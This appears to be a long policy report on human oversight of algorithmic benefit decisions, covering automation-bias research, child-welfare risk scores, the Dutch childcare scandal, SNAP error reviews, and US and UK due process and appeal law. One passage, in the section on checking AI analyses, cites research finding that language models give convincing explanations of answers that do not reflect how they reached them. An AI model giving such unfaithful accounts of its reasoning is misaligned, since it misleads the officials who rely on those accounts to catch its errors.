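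Audits would not remove every inconsistency, because two competent clinicians can disagree about the same person. The department could limit the effect of these disagreements by letting an assessor move someone by one level on her own and requiring a second clinician to approve any bigger change. It could also have a small central team make all overrides, as the referral route partly does. That team would probably be more consistent than thousands of assessors, but its members would not have met the person, and people who are deteriorating quickly might suffer while they waited for an answer.

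An audit of overrides also cannot show whether the eight levels are right. The Hindustan Times article explains that experts used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need. Nobody seems to have followed a large group of people to see what care they received and how well it worked. The article suggests that the algorithm may also give systematically less funding than experts would. If so, assessors would have to override it constantly, and it would be better to correct the algorithm than to correct its results one at a time.

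The independent review could test much of this before the government decides on the override. Several clinicians could separately assess the same few hundred people without seeing the algorithm's result. If they often disagreed, the government would have a stronger case for making the algorithm's result binding. If they mostly agreed with one another but not with the algorithm, a rule that stops assessors from correcting it would be hard to defend.

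## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Letting an assessor overrule the aged care algorithm would help people only if she overruled it in the right cases. Laws that require human review are generally based on the assumption that reviewers can recognize those cases. Researchers have tested this assumption in laboratories, courts and child protection offices, but much less often in benefit offices.

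### Green's case against human oversight

The assumption that reviewers catch the machine's errors is mostly false, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022). Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other papers that set out the role people should play when governments use algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does; 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion; and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

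Green argues that people do all of this badly. They often defer to software, which can lead to two kinds of mistake. An official may miss a problem, such as four years missing from Vera's earnings record, because the software raised no alert. Or she may act on bad advice, for example by stopping a payment even though a payslip in the file shows the software is wrong.

When people do disagree with an algorithm, they tend to do so in the wrong cases. American judges regularly overrode tools that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The usual remedies have also disappointed. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations sometimes make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.

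Green thinks the task itself makes errors hard to catch. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making them.

Green's other objection is that requiring human review makes a flawed system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. Green replies that if the court did not trust the tool on its own, it had little evidence for trusting it with a judge. Review also gives the agency someone to blame. Austria's public employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. This part of the objection would hold even if reviewers were good at their work, because managers could still use them to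 deflect responsibility for choosing the software.

Green does not want governments to let software decide alone. He wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, to produce evidence that the proposed form of review works, and to win public approval before using the system. Most current laws only require an agency to assign a human reviewer.

Much of Green's evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can check on the day of the decision. Benefit decisions depend mostly on facts that already exist, such as last month's wages. An official who telephones Vera's employer gets information that the software does not have. Green's evidence therefore counts less against reviewers who gather facts than against those who give a second opinion on the same data the software used.

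### Experiments on automated advice

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for two ways people misuse advice, automation bias and selective adherence. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, for instance when software flags a claimant with a foreign name. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made an imagined personnel decision after seeing a prediction that the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert.

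In an experiment with 605 people, participants showed no automation bias, meaning they followed the algorithm's advice no more than the expert's. Another experiment, with 904 people, also found no automation bias, but it did find selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected that the then recent childcare benefits scandal had made the officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, officials may become less alert as memories of the scandal fade.

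These results are reassuring about officials' attitudes to software, but they do not show that officials catch its mistakes. An official who trusts human experts too much, and algorithms just as much, would show no automation bias on this test.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect advice from a decision aid in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. These percentages are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. If the aid had been wrong in a fifth of the trials, for example, the public would have accepted 45% of its errors. The comparison between the two kinds of mistake also depends on how often the advice was right.

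Neither the cadets nor the public do a benefit official's job. At least one randomised trial with caseworkers has tested a chatbot that answers factual questions. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food stamps, reports that the chatbot could help them when its answers were accurate. An agency would also need to know how often caseworkers notice wrong answers.

One of the DWP's tools suggests a matching profile for people who claim Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. An official reviews each case before deciding it. But the department acknowledges in its risk assessment that this review could be less meaningful if officials simply accept the software's suggestion, according to *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly.

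### Faulty risk scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors in real work comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline to report that a child may be abused or neglected, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, screeners have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from public records. The software marks a case as a "mandatory" investigation if the score for the risk that the county will remove a child from home is at least 18. A screener can still decline to investigate, but needs a supervisor's approval.

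The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the screeners had seen scores based on faulty data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown to the screeners. They studied 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, excluding those on which the screener had no choice.

The screeners were clearly using the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but their choice of reports changed. Among cases that the recalculated scores put in the mandatory group, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

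Screeners also resisted some of the software's errors. They investigated 66% of all cases that the software marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those where the label was wrong. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators' later decisions suggest that the screeners had chosen well. After visiting the family, investigators offered services in more than half of the cases with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others in that band.

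The screeners still investigated more than half of the families wrongly given a mandatory label, though some of these families may have needed an investigation anyway, because a caller's account can be alarming whatever the score. Outside the top band, the screeners showed little sign of spotting scores that were too high. In a benefit system, this is the error that a reviewer most needs to catch, because it puts an innocent claimant under suspicion.

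De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well partly because they could still open the original records and see a family's real history where the model had received a zero. The screeners had also learned the job before the county introduced the score, and new staff might not have the same skill. It may also have helped that the tool showed no explanation, because screeners might have trusted a neat summary of the data and stopped looking at the records.

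The study's main benchmark is the recalculated score, which is only the model's estimate with the correct data. The study therefore shows that screeners could often compensate for bad input, but it is weaker evidence on whether they could tell when the model itself was wrong. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result but contrasts it with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse.

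### A trial with hospital records

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in another American county, measured what happened to the children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. The researchers chose at random which families' risk scores the teams could consult, in a sample of 4,681. The teams could ignore the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where they had access to it.

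Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children in cases where the teams had access to the score, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. They did not simply send investigators to the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them some work in reviewing a family's history, so they talked more about recent changes. The gains were mostly in the more complicated cases.

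This is strong evidence that an algorithm can help people who keep full discretion, but weaker evidence that people improve an algorithm. Legal and practical obstacles ruled out a comparison group of cases decided by the score alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how such a group would have fared. They conclude that workers with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

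The social workers discussed each report as a group and had information that the model lacked. Benefit officials rarely work in these conditions. An official who works alone through 200 proposed refusals has much less chance to notice a mistake.

### Childcare benefit officials who saw a score without a reason

Research on automation bias has often looked for its causes in the limits of human attention and reasoning. *How context matters* (2025), an article in the Journal of European Social Policy, draws attention to the setting in which frontline staff oversee automated welfare decisions. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials worked in a setting that gave them little chance to protect parents from the software.

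The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past applications to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Computer Weekly notes that the model disproportionately flagged families with low incomes or from ethnic minorities.

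Like an aged care assessor who cannot see the equations, an official who sees only a high score does not know which facts to check, so she has to search the whole file for a problem. Files on childcare costs contain contracts, invoices and bank statements for every month, so a long enough search will often find a missing signature or a payment that does not match. The official may then believe that the flag was right, although she might have found the same defect in a low-scoring parent's file. She also cannot see that nationality contributed to the score, so she cannot object to its use.

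The tax administration often reclaimed a whole year's allowance because a parent had not paid part of her own share of the costs, or could not prove that she had. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Thousands of families fell into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Software was only part of the cause. Officials also ran their own fraud investigations into childminding agencies and stopped payments to the agencies' clients as a group. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families affected by one such investigation. People had chosen to suspect those parents, so more human involvement of the same kind would not have helped them. They needed an official who would look at each family's evidence separately and had the power to reclaim only what that family owed.

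### Avola and the errors that nobody counted

Caseworkers in a Dutch city use a program called Avola to assess claims for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that its developers wrote from the legislation, rather than a risk model, and recommends an answer, but the caseworker decides. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) used a method from safety engineering to work out how this arrangement might fail. They interviewed or held workshops with eight people. Four worked for the city, two for a municipal ombudsman and two for civil society organisations, and none was a caseworker.

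In one of the study's hypothetical scenarios, a government database contains an out-of-date entry. Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts and recommends a refusal. The caseworker doesn't suspect an error because she believes the program simply implements the law, and the claimant loses a benefit he is entitled to. The study gives no evidence of how often this happens.

A legal adviser in the group raised the further possibility that caseworkers might be short of time and reluctant to disagree with Avola, since they would have to justify a departure in writing and quality assurance staff would check it. The adviser was describing what the city's public register of algorithms left out, and was guessing about the caseworkers' experience.

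The Allegheny screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory investigation, but still did so in about a third of cases. They might have done so more often without that requirement. Green lists written justification and supervisors' approval among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

In its assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights, the city had to say how it measured errors. It wrote that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. Without a number, nobody can tell whether the caseworkers are doing well.

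### What review costs and what it saves

An agency that pays for review needs to know how many errors its officials will correct and how many they will introduce. In a hypothetical example, an agency's software makes 100,000 decisions a year, of which 5,000 are wrong, and officials review every decision. They correct 40% of the wrong decisions, or 2,000, which leaves 3,000. They also wrongly reverse 1% of the 95,000 correct decisions, which creates 950 new errors. The agency ends up with 3,950 wrong decisions.

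Even a low rate of wrong reversals matters, as with the aged care override, because most decisions were already correct. Here wrong reversals cancel almost half of the improvement, and at a rate of 2.1% they would cancel all of it.

At 6 minutes a case, the review takes 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time posts. At 30 minutes a case it takes 50,000 hours, or about 31 posts.

The agency could instead review only refusals and cuts. Suppose these make up 20,000 of the 100,000 decisions and contain 2,500 of the errors, while the other 2,500 errors are awards that are too high. Suppose also that officials spend 30 minutes on each review, which leaves time for a telephone call, and correct 70% of errors instead of 40%, but still wrongly reverse 1% of correct decisions.

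| What officials review | Hours a year | People wrongly refused or cut | People paid too much | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Every decision, 6 minutes each | 10,000 | 2,275 | 1,675 | 3,950 |
| Refusals and cuts, 6 minutes each | 2,000 | 1,500 | 2,675 | 4,175 |
| Refusals and cuts, 30 minutes each | 10,000 | 750 | 2,675 | 3,425 |
| Every decision, 30 minutes each | 50,000 | 1,525 | 925 | 2,450 |

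Quickly reviewing every decision removes 1,050 errors, but it barely reduces the number of people who wrongly lose money. Officials restore payments to 1,000 of them but refuse or cut the correct awards of 775 others. If the agency spends the same 10,000 hours on longer reviews of refusals and cuts, only 750 people wrongly lose money.

The drawback is that the number of people the agency overpays rises from 2,500 to 2,675, because nobody checks the awards and officials wrongly reverse 175 correct refusals. Some of those people may later have to repay money they spent in good faith. The agency could limit this by checking a random sample of awards and requiring a second official's approval before a reviewer cuts an award.

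Reviewing only refusals and cuts works well here partly because 12.5% of them are wrong, compared with about 3% of awards. If only 5% of refusals and cuts were wrong, the six-minute review would correct 400 errors and create 190, a much smaller net gain.

An agency can't take the two reviewer percentages from the research, because none of the studies measured both in a benefit office. It could measure them itself by mixing test cases with known answers into its officials' ordinary work. The software would propose the right answer in some test cases and the wrong one in others, and no real claimant would be affected. This would also provide the evidence that Green wants from agencies before they rely on human review.

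### A simulation of food stamp reviews

American states now have a strong financial reason to review food stamp (SNAP) payments. From October 2027, a state that gets 6% or more of its benefit spending wrong will have to pay a share of the cost of the benefits, starting at 5%. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated ways of having experienced staff check cases before the state pays.

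In one method, a risk model chooses cases and a reviewer looks for errors in parts of each file, such as income. In another, a large language model compares the documents in each file and flags discrepancies, such as wages that do not match a payslip. When the two methods are combined, the reviewer checks the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searches the cases without flags.

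In the simulation, 27 states, counting the District of Columbia, began at or above the 6% threshold. The combined method brought 26 of them below it, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for flags alone. In the typical state where both the combined method and risk scores alone worked, risk scores alone took about seven times as much staff time.

Chohlas-Wood used real records of past payment errors but no real reviewers, and he assumed how well the software and the staff would perform. He assumed that the software would flag 80% of the errors it could detect, and that a reviewer would correct 80% of the real errors among those flags, taking five minutes each. He assumed that an ordinary check of one part of a file would take ten minutes and succeed half the time. These assumptions favour flags over ordinary checks. The combined method stayed cheaper in most states when he varied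 the assumptions one at a time, but only a trial could show whether real reviewers would correct 80% of the flagged errors.

The simulation also leaves out some ways reviewers go wrong. A false flag takes five minutes of a reviewer's time but never leads her to change a correct payment, so the rate that was 1% in the invented example is zero here. Each check also succeeds or fails independently of the others. In a real office, someone who has just dismissed 20 false flags may pay less attention to the next one, which might be right.

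One state timed its staff and found that they took less than five minutes a case when they looked only for errors in income. It projected that checking selected cases would reduce its error rate by about a quarter.

The official error rate covers only households that receive food stamps, so it leaves out those the state wrongly refused. A state that wants to avoid the penalty therefore has more reason to check its payments than its refusals. Chohlas-Wood says his simulation does not show whether these tools would reduce wrongful refusals, and warns that the checks could delay payments or lead to more requests for documents.

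### Checking an analysis without redoing it

The language model in that simulation is a general-purpose AI, which can follow written instructions to do almost any task involving text. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review makes little sense for many of the tasks that public services want to give general-purpose AI. Their paper, which has not yet been peer reviewed, is about policing, but they expect the same problem elsewhere.

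They accept that people can oversee a narrow tool, such as one that produces a risk score. The official does not have to repeat the calculation, because her job is to add information the tool does not have. General-purpose AI takes over the official's own work of reading the evidence and drawing conclusions. To check its analysis for errors, she must already know the right answer or work it out herself, in which case the software has saved her no work.

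Suppose that software condenses Vera's 80-page file into a one-page summary and leaves out a letter in which her former employer admits that he never reported her wages. Every sentence in the summary may be true. To discover the letter, an official would have to read the full file, which would make the summary unnecessary. Asking the software to explain its summary may not help. Relins and Birks cite research in which language models produced convincing explanations of their answers that did not reflect how they had reached them.

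Some claims are much easier to check than to discover. If the software reports that an official entered wages of £410 a week but the payslip on page 12 shows £140, a reviewer can open page 12 and check in a minute. She does not have to redo the analysis or consider the software's reasons. The flags in the food stamp simulation can be checked in the same way.

But this reply covers only the problems that the software reports. A reviewer who checks a flag on page 12 learns nothing about an unflagged error on page 63. An agency can reduce the risk of missing such errors by using flags only to add to its ordinary checks, so that an error the software overlooks is no harder to find than before. Chohlas-Wood's combined method instead gives a flagged case no further search, so one trivial flag could prevent an official from finding a serious mistake in the same file.

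The agency could estimate how often the software leaves something out by having officials decide a small random sample of cases without seeing what the software produced, as in the blind reassessments proposed for aged care. Deciding 500 of its 100,000 cases this way, at an hour each, would take 500 hours. The agency would have to repeat this when the developer changed the model because, as Relins and Birks point out, findings about one version may not hold for the next.

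Relins and Birks doubt that tests of whether reviewers catch errors can work for open-ended writing, where people may disagree about the correct answer. This is less of a problem for benefits that depend on income, because the law usually fixes one correct amount. American auditors already establish that amount for a random sample of food stamp cases by rechecking the files and interviewing the claimants. But a written account of how a disability affects someone's life has no single correct version. For that kind of evidence, Relins and Birks are probably right that an official has to personally read the file and speak to the claimant.

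## Notice, hearings and appeals

A claimant who challenges a decision can sometimes make an official read her file and listen to her. Depending on the country and the benefit, she may be able to reply before a payment stops, ask for an internal review, appeal to an independent tribunal, or sue. All these routes begin with a letter or online message notifying her of the decision, which may be the only account of it she sees.

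Suppose Vera's agency writes that her rent supplement will end on 1 March "because your income has changed". She can't tell what the agency thinks she earns. A better letter would say that her old employer reported paying her £140 in January, and that the agency counted this as new earnings. Vera would recognise the £140 as holiday pay and know that a payslip would prove it. She would need time to find the payslip, and enough money to live on until someone read it. That person would need to be able to open the wage record, see how the software had used it, and change the result.

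American courts have spelled out many of these requirements because the US Constitution bars states from taking someone's property without due process of law, which broadly means a fair procedure.

### A hearing before welfare stops

In the late 1960s, a New York City caseworker who doubted that a welfare recipient was still eligible discussed this with her and could then recommend ending her aid. If a supervisor agreed, the city sent her a letter giving the reasons, and she had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. She could send that official a written statement but could not meet him. If he confirmed the decision, the aid stopped immediately. She could have a full hearing, where she could speak and question witnesses, only after the aid had stopped.

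The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must give a welfare recipient a hearing before ending her benefits. The state must also give her timely notice with detailed reasons, and let her present evidence in person and question any witnesses against her. She may bring a lawyer, though the state need not provide one. The decision-maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the decision under review, and must rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing and explain the conclusion. The hearing can be informal, and the court did not object to seven days' notice in itself.

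The court's main reason was that people on welfare have nothing else to live on. Someone who loses her aid by mistake has to spend her time finding money for food and rent, which makes it harder for her to fight the decision. The court also thought written statements were a poor substitute for a conversation, because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case and a statement written in advance cannot respond to the official's concerns as they arise. Online forms share this weakness, especially the MiDAS questionnaire in Michigan, which let people answer only by ticking boxes.

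New York argued that stopping payments before a hearing saved money, because most people never challenged the decision and the state could rarely recover anything from those who lost. The court accepted that earlier hearings would cost more but thought the state could limit the expense by holding them quickly.

Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing. He also predicted that agencies would investigate applicants for longer if they knew how hard it would be to stop their benefits later. *Goldberg* protects people who already receive welfare, so an agency can still leave a new applicant without money for months while it considers her claim.

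### Why disability benefits can stop first

Six years later the Supreme Court declined to extend the same right to disability insurance, which American workers earn through payroll taxes. George Eldridge had received disability payments since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a back condition. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it thought he was no longer disabled. The letter gave reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He disputed part of the diagnosis in writing, but the agency stood by its view and his payments ended.

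In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce the risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

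On the first factor, the court reasoned that disability insurance does not depend on poverty, so Eldridge might have savings, a working spouse or a claim to other help. On the second, it thought that medical reports were more reliable than the disputed personal accounts in many welfare cases, and that doctors could explain their findings well in writing. On the third, it noted that money spent on hearings and on ineligible people might reduce what was left for deserving claimants. The court therefore found the existing procedure sufficient, although someone who lost benefits could wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing.

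Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called the assumption about Eldridge's resources speculative. The Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

*Mathews* gives agencies more freedom than *Goldberg*, but an agency that relies on software cannot assume that *Mathews* permits every kind of automatic cut-off. Eldridge saw the reasons and a summary of the evidence before his benefits stopped. The second factor also depends on how reliable the evidence is. If an agency replaced doctors' reports with a data match as unreliable as HMRC's travel data, a hearing before the cut-off would prevent far more mistakes.

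### Checking a match before acting on it

Congress dealt with data matching more directly in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. Under the Act, an agency that finds a discrepancy through a covered match may not suspend, reduce or end a federal benefit until it has independently verified the information. It must also send the person its findings, explain how to contest them, and wait until the deadline for a reply has passed. The deadline is 30 days unless the benefit's own rules set another.

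The Act also defines verification. Where relevant, the agency must investigate and confirm how much income or property the person had, whether she could use it, and when she had it. The second check would protect a woman whose name is on her mother's bank account but who cannot spend the money. The third check would have ruled out Robodebt's income averaging.

*Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022), a report for Congress, quotes the House committee that considered the verification rule in 1990. The committee wanted to ensure that computers did not affect people's rights automatically "without human involvement", and that nobody lost a benefit merely because of a "raw hit". But the Act's text does not say that a person must do the checking. An agency might have software look for the same fact in a second database, which would prove little if that database had copied its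 entry from the first, as happened with Vera's false death record.

The protection has other gaps. Since 1990, an agency's Data Integrity Board, a committee of senior officials, has been able to waive verification if the match shows only who received a benefit from another agency and how much. To do so, the board must be highly confident that the information is accurate. The Act also exempts several kinds of match, including some for tax administration and some by inspectors general looking for fraud. Ortiz notes that the Act does not apply to matches with private bodies' data, and that the Government Accountability Office found agencies interpreting its scope differently.

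A waiver may make the rules harder to enforce. Before agencies match records, they normally have to sign a written agreement that explains how they will verify the results, and they must give a copy to anyone who asks. In September 2025 the Treasury announced a four-year waiver of this requirement for eligible matches through its Do Not Pay system. According to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (2025), other data-sharing agreements will preserve the safeguards.

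The waiver covers the subsection on written agreements, and the separate duty to verify a match and notify the person still applies. But without a public matching agreement, a claimant's lawyer may find it harder to learn how the agency was supposed to check the information.

### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Verification rules help when the software uses an incorrect fact. But in Arkansas and Idaho, people lost care because of how an algorithm converted facts into hours or money, and the letters they received did not explain the conversion.

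Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled and older people at home. Until 2016, nurses assessed what each person could do and used their judgement to set the number of hours. The state's Department of Human Services then started using an algorithm to set the hours. Nurses still asked the assessment questions, but the software used about 60 of the answers to place each person in a group, which determined their hours. According to The Verge's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and her nurse could not change the result.

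In November 2016 a federal judge found in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* that the state's letters did not adequately explain the reductions. Someone whose health had not improved could not tell from such a letter whether the nurse had recorded a wrong answer, the software had a fault, or the state had decided that people like her should get less. She would need different evidence to challenge each. The Verge reported that an assessor had recorded no foot problems for one man because his foot had been amputated. He could have corrected that if he had known the answer mattered.

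The litigation revealed that the software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account properly for diabetes. The program also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. To find either mistake, an official reviewing one case would have needed the algorithm's instructions and someone able to test the software against them.

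A second case, in the state courts, concerned how Arkansas had introduced the algorithm. State law required the department to tell the public about the new method and invite comments, and the recipients argued that it had not properly done so. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour in 2017. The following year a judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it adopted the method lawfully. The rulings protected recipients' hours but did not give them a right to have a nurse set those hours. The state moved to a different assessment system in 2019.

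Idaho used a formula to set budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell in 2011, the state did not explain why in its letters and at first treated the formula as a trade secret. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that stopped the state from reducing budgets without proper notice. A year later, the trial court found that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the recipients, said that problems with the data had led the state to discard about two-thirds of the records it had collected to build the formula.

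The trial court ordered Idaho to improve and regularly test its method of setting budgets, explain the budgets better, and make sure that people had a suitable representative to help them appeal. Some members of the group could not have used even a clear letter on their own. Under a settlement approved in 2017, the state agreed to develop a new method.

As agencies can fairly point out, a page of regression equations would not help most claimants. An agency could instead send claimants a letter listing the answers that reduced the budget and what changed since the previous year, and give the full formula to the claimant's representative and the reviewer. Idaho argued that its formula was a trade secret and withheld it from everyone who might have found the fault.

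### Tennessee's letters and missing categories

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, covers about 1.7 million people. In March 2019 it began using a new computer system, TEDS, to decide who was eligible. After people sued over lost cover, a federal judge ruled in *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024) that the programme had violated the Constitution, the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

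A person can qualify for TennCare through any of dozens of categories. The judge found that errors in the programming and design of TEDS had led TennCare to overlook some categories, even when it had the necessary information. TennCare nevertheless told people in its letters that it had considered every category, every rule and all the facts.

Suppose a woman has been disabled since she was 15 and receives Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for disabled and older people with little money. When her father retires, she becomes entitled to a Social Security payment based on his work, which makes her income too high for SSI. Federal law requires Medicaid to ignore the new payment when deciding whether she still qualifies. If the software doesn't account for her having received SSI, it will compare her full income with the ordinary limit and end her cover. The letter she gets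 will give the correct figure for her income but won't mention that a different rule applies to her.

TennCare's letters cited a 95-page set of regulations, which the judge held was not an adequate explanation. The letters also left out two ways to get back into the programme. People who missed a deadline could ask TennCare to excuse them for a good reason, and people who had not sent documents could have their eligibility reconsidered if they sent them within 90 days.

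TennCare refused hearings to people whose appeals did not raise a "valid factual dispute", and the judge found that this policy denied hearings to people who were entitled to them. The woman in the example might write that she was still disabled and needed her medicine. TennCare could accept both statements and still refuse her a hearing on the ground that she had not disputed any fact in its letter. She would have to explain a category she had never heard of to get a hearing with someone who might recognise it. The judge also rejected TennCare's policy of refusing exceptions or hearings to people who said that its letters had never arrived.

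The recipients lost on some points, including their claim that TennCare's in-person help for disabled people was unlawful, which they failed to prove. The judge left open what the state would have to change. The two sides were due to enter mediation first, and the state could appeal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *TennCare violated healthcare rights of Tennessee Medicaid beneficiaries, judge rules*. The ruling came more than five years after the launch of TEDS. The judge wrote that "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" should not determine whether people receive the healthcare they are entitled to.

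### Two stages in Britain

In Britain, most people who disagree with a decision by the Department for Work and Pensions must first ask for a mandatory reconsideration, an internal review that the government introduced in 2013. They normally have a month to ask, though the department can accept a late request. An official looks at the decision again and may phone for more information, but the law sets no general deadline for an answer. The claimant can appeal to an independent tribunal only after receiving that answer, and normally has a month to do so.

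Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps with the extra costs of disability. The DWP changed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the PIP decisions it reconsidered in 2024 and early 2025, whereas tribunals found for the claimant in about two-thirds of the PIP appeals they decided at a hearing. The DWP also changes some decisions after the claimant has appealed but before the hearing, so the tribunal figure leaves out some of the most obvious mistakes.

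Part of the gap may come from how the two bodies look at a case. A PIP tribunal usually consists of a judge, a doctor and someone with experience of disability, who can ask the claimant how she cooks or washes. When tribunal judges recorded their reasons for changing disability decisions in the early 2010s, they often cited persuasive oral evidence. This supports what the Supreme Court said about written statements in *Goldberg*, and suggests that a DWP official who phoned the claimant could get some of the same evidence months earlier.

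A compulsory first stage can spare people a tribunal when the mistake is simple. But people must challenge the decision twice to reach a tribunal, and someone who is ill may take the first refusal as final. The wait can also leave people without money. Claimants whom the DWP found fit for work could receive Employment and Support Allowance while they appealed, but not while they waited for the compulsory reconsideration. In 2020 the High Court held in *Connor* that requiring reconsideration in those cases unlawfully restricted access to the tribunal.

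### What appeal figures can prove

A high proportion of appeals can succeed even when only a small proportion of all decisions are overturned, because most decisions are never appealed. If two-thirds of appeals succeed, critics may conclude that most decisions are wrong, while the government can reply that very few are ever overturned. British ministers used to point out that claimants had appealed about a tenth of all PIP decisions and won at a hearing in about a twentieth of all decisions.

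The same argument arose in *Mathews*. Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6% among people who had appealed after an unsuccessful reconsideration. Reversals made up 12.2% of all refusals and cut-offs, or 3.3% excluding mistakes that the agency had corrected at reconsideration, which typically took two months. The court was wary of all three figures, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage. In 30% to 40% of appealed cases, the agency had arranged a new medical examination.

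A successful appeal may therefore mean that the first official ignored the evidence, never asked for it, or could not have seen it because it did not yet exist. Only the first two suggest a fault in how the agency makes decisions. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, as with the aged care reviews in Australia, so even an agency that rarely makes mistakes can lose most of its appeals.

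A low appeal rate is no better evidence of accuracy. In the invented example below, two agencies each refuse 10,000 claims, and the tribunal always decides correctly.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 4,000 |
| Appeals from people wrongly refused | 300 | 300 |
| Appeals from people rightly refused | 200 | 200 |
| Share of refusals appealed | 5% | 5% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 60% | 60% |
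| People wrongly refused who never appeal | 200 | 3,700 |

The published figures would be identical, even though Agency B makes eight times as many mistakes. Its letters may be so vague that people don't realise they have a case. Only a random check of refusals would reveal the difference.

Appeals help agencies find out why decisions go wrong. If tribunals keep reversing decisions on evidence already in the file, the agency should look at its software or staff training. If claimants keep winning with a document nobody asked them for, the agency should ask for it at the start.

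### Nevada's AI-drafted rulings

Software may also help decide a claimant's appeal against an automated decision. In 2024 Nevada approved a contract worth about $1.4 million for a Google system to draft rulings in unemployment benefit appeals. In these appeals, an official called a referee hears from the claimant and often from the former employer. Under the plan, a language model would analyse the hearing transcript and other documents and propose a ruling for the referee to check.

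The state had a large backlog of appeals from the pandemic, and people who win an appeal need their money quickly. Officials said a referee took about three hours to write a ruling and the system might cut this to five minutes in some cases, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (2024). They promised that a person would review every ruling before it went out.

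A lawyer from Nevada Legal Services replied that the state would save that much time only if the review was very cursory. A referee who has just held the hearing is more likely than someone who sees only the summary to notice that the draft has the wrong date of dismissal. But like an official checking a summary, she could miss that the draft leaves something out, such as the employer's admission that he never gave a warning, unless she went back to the transcript. Reading the record of a one-hour hearing takes much longer than five minutes.

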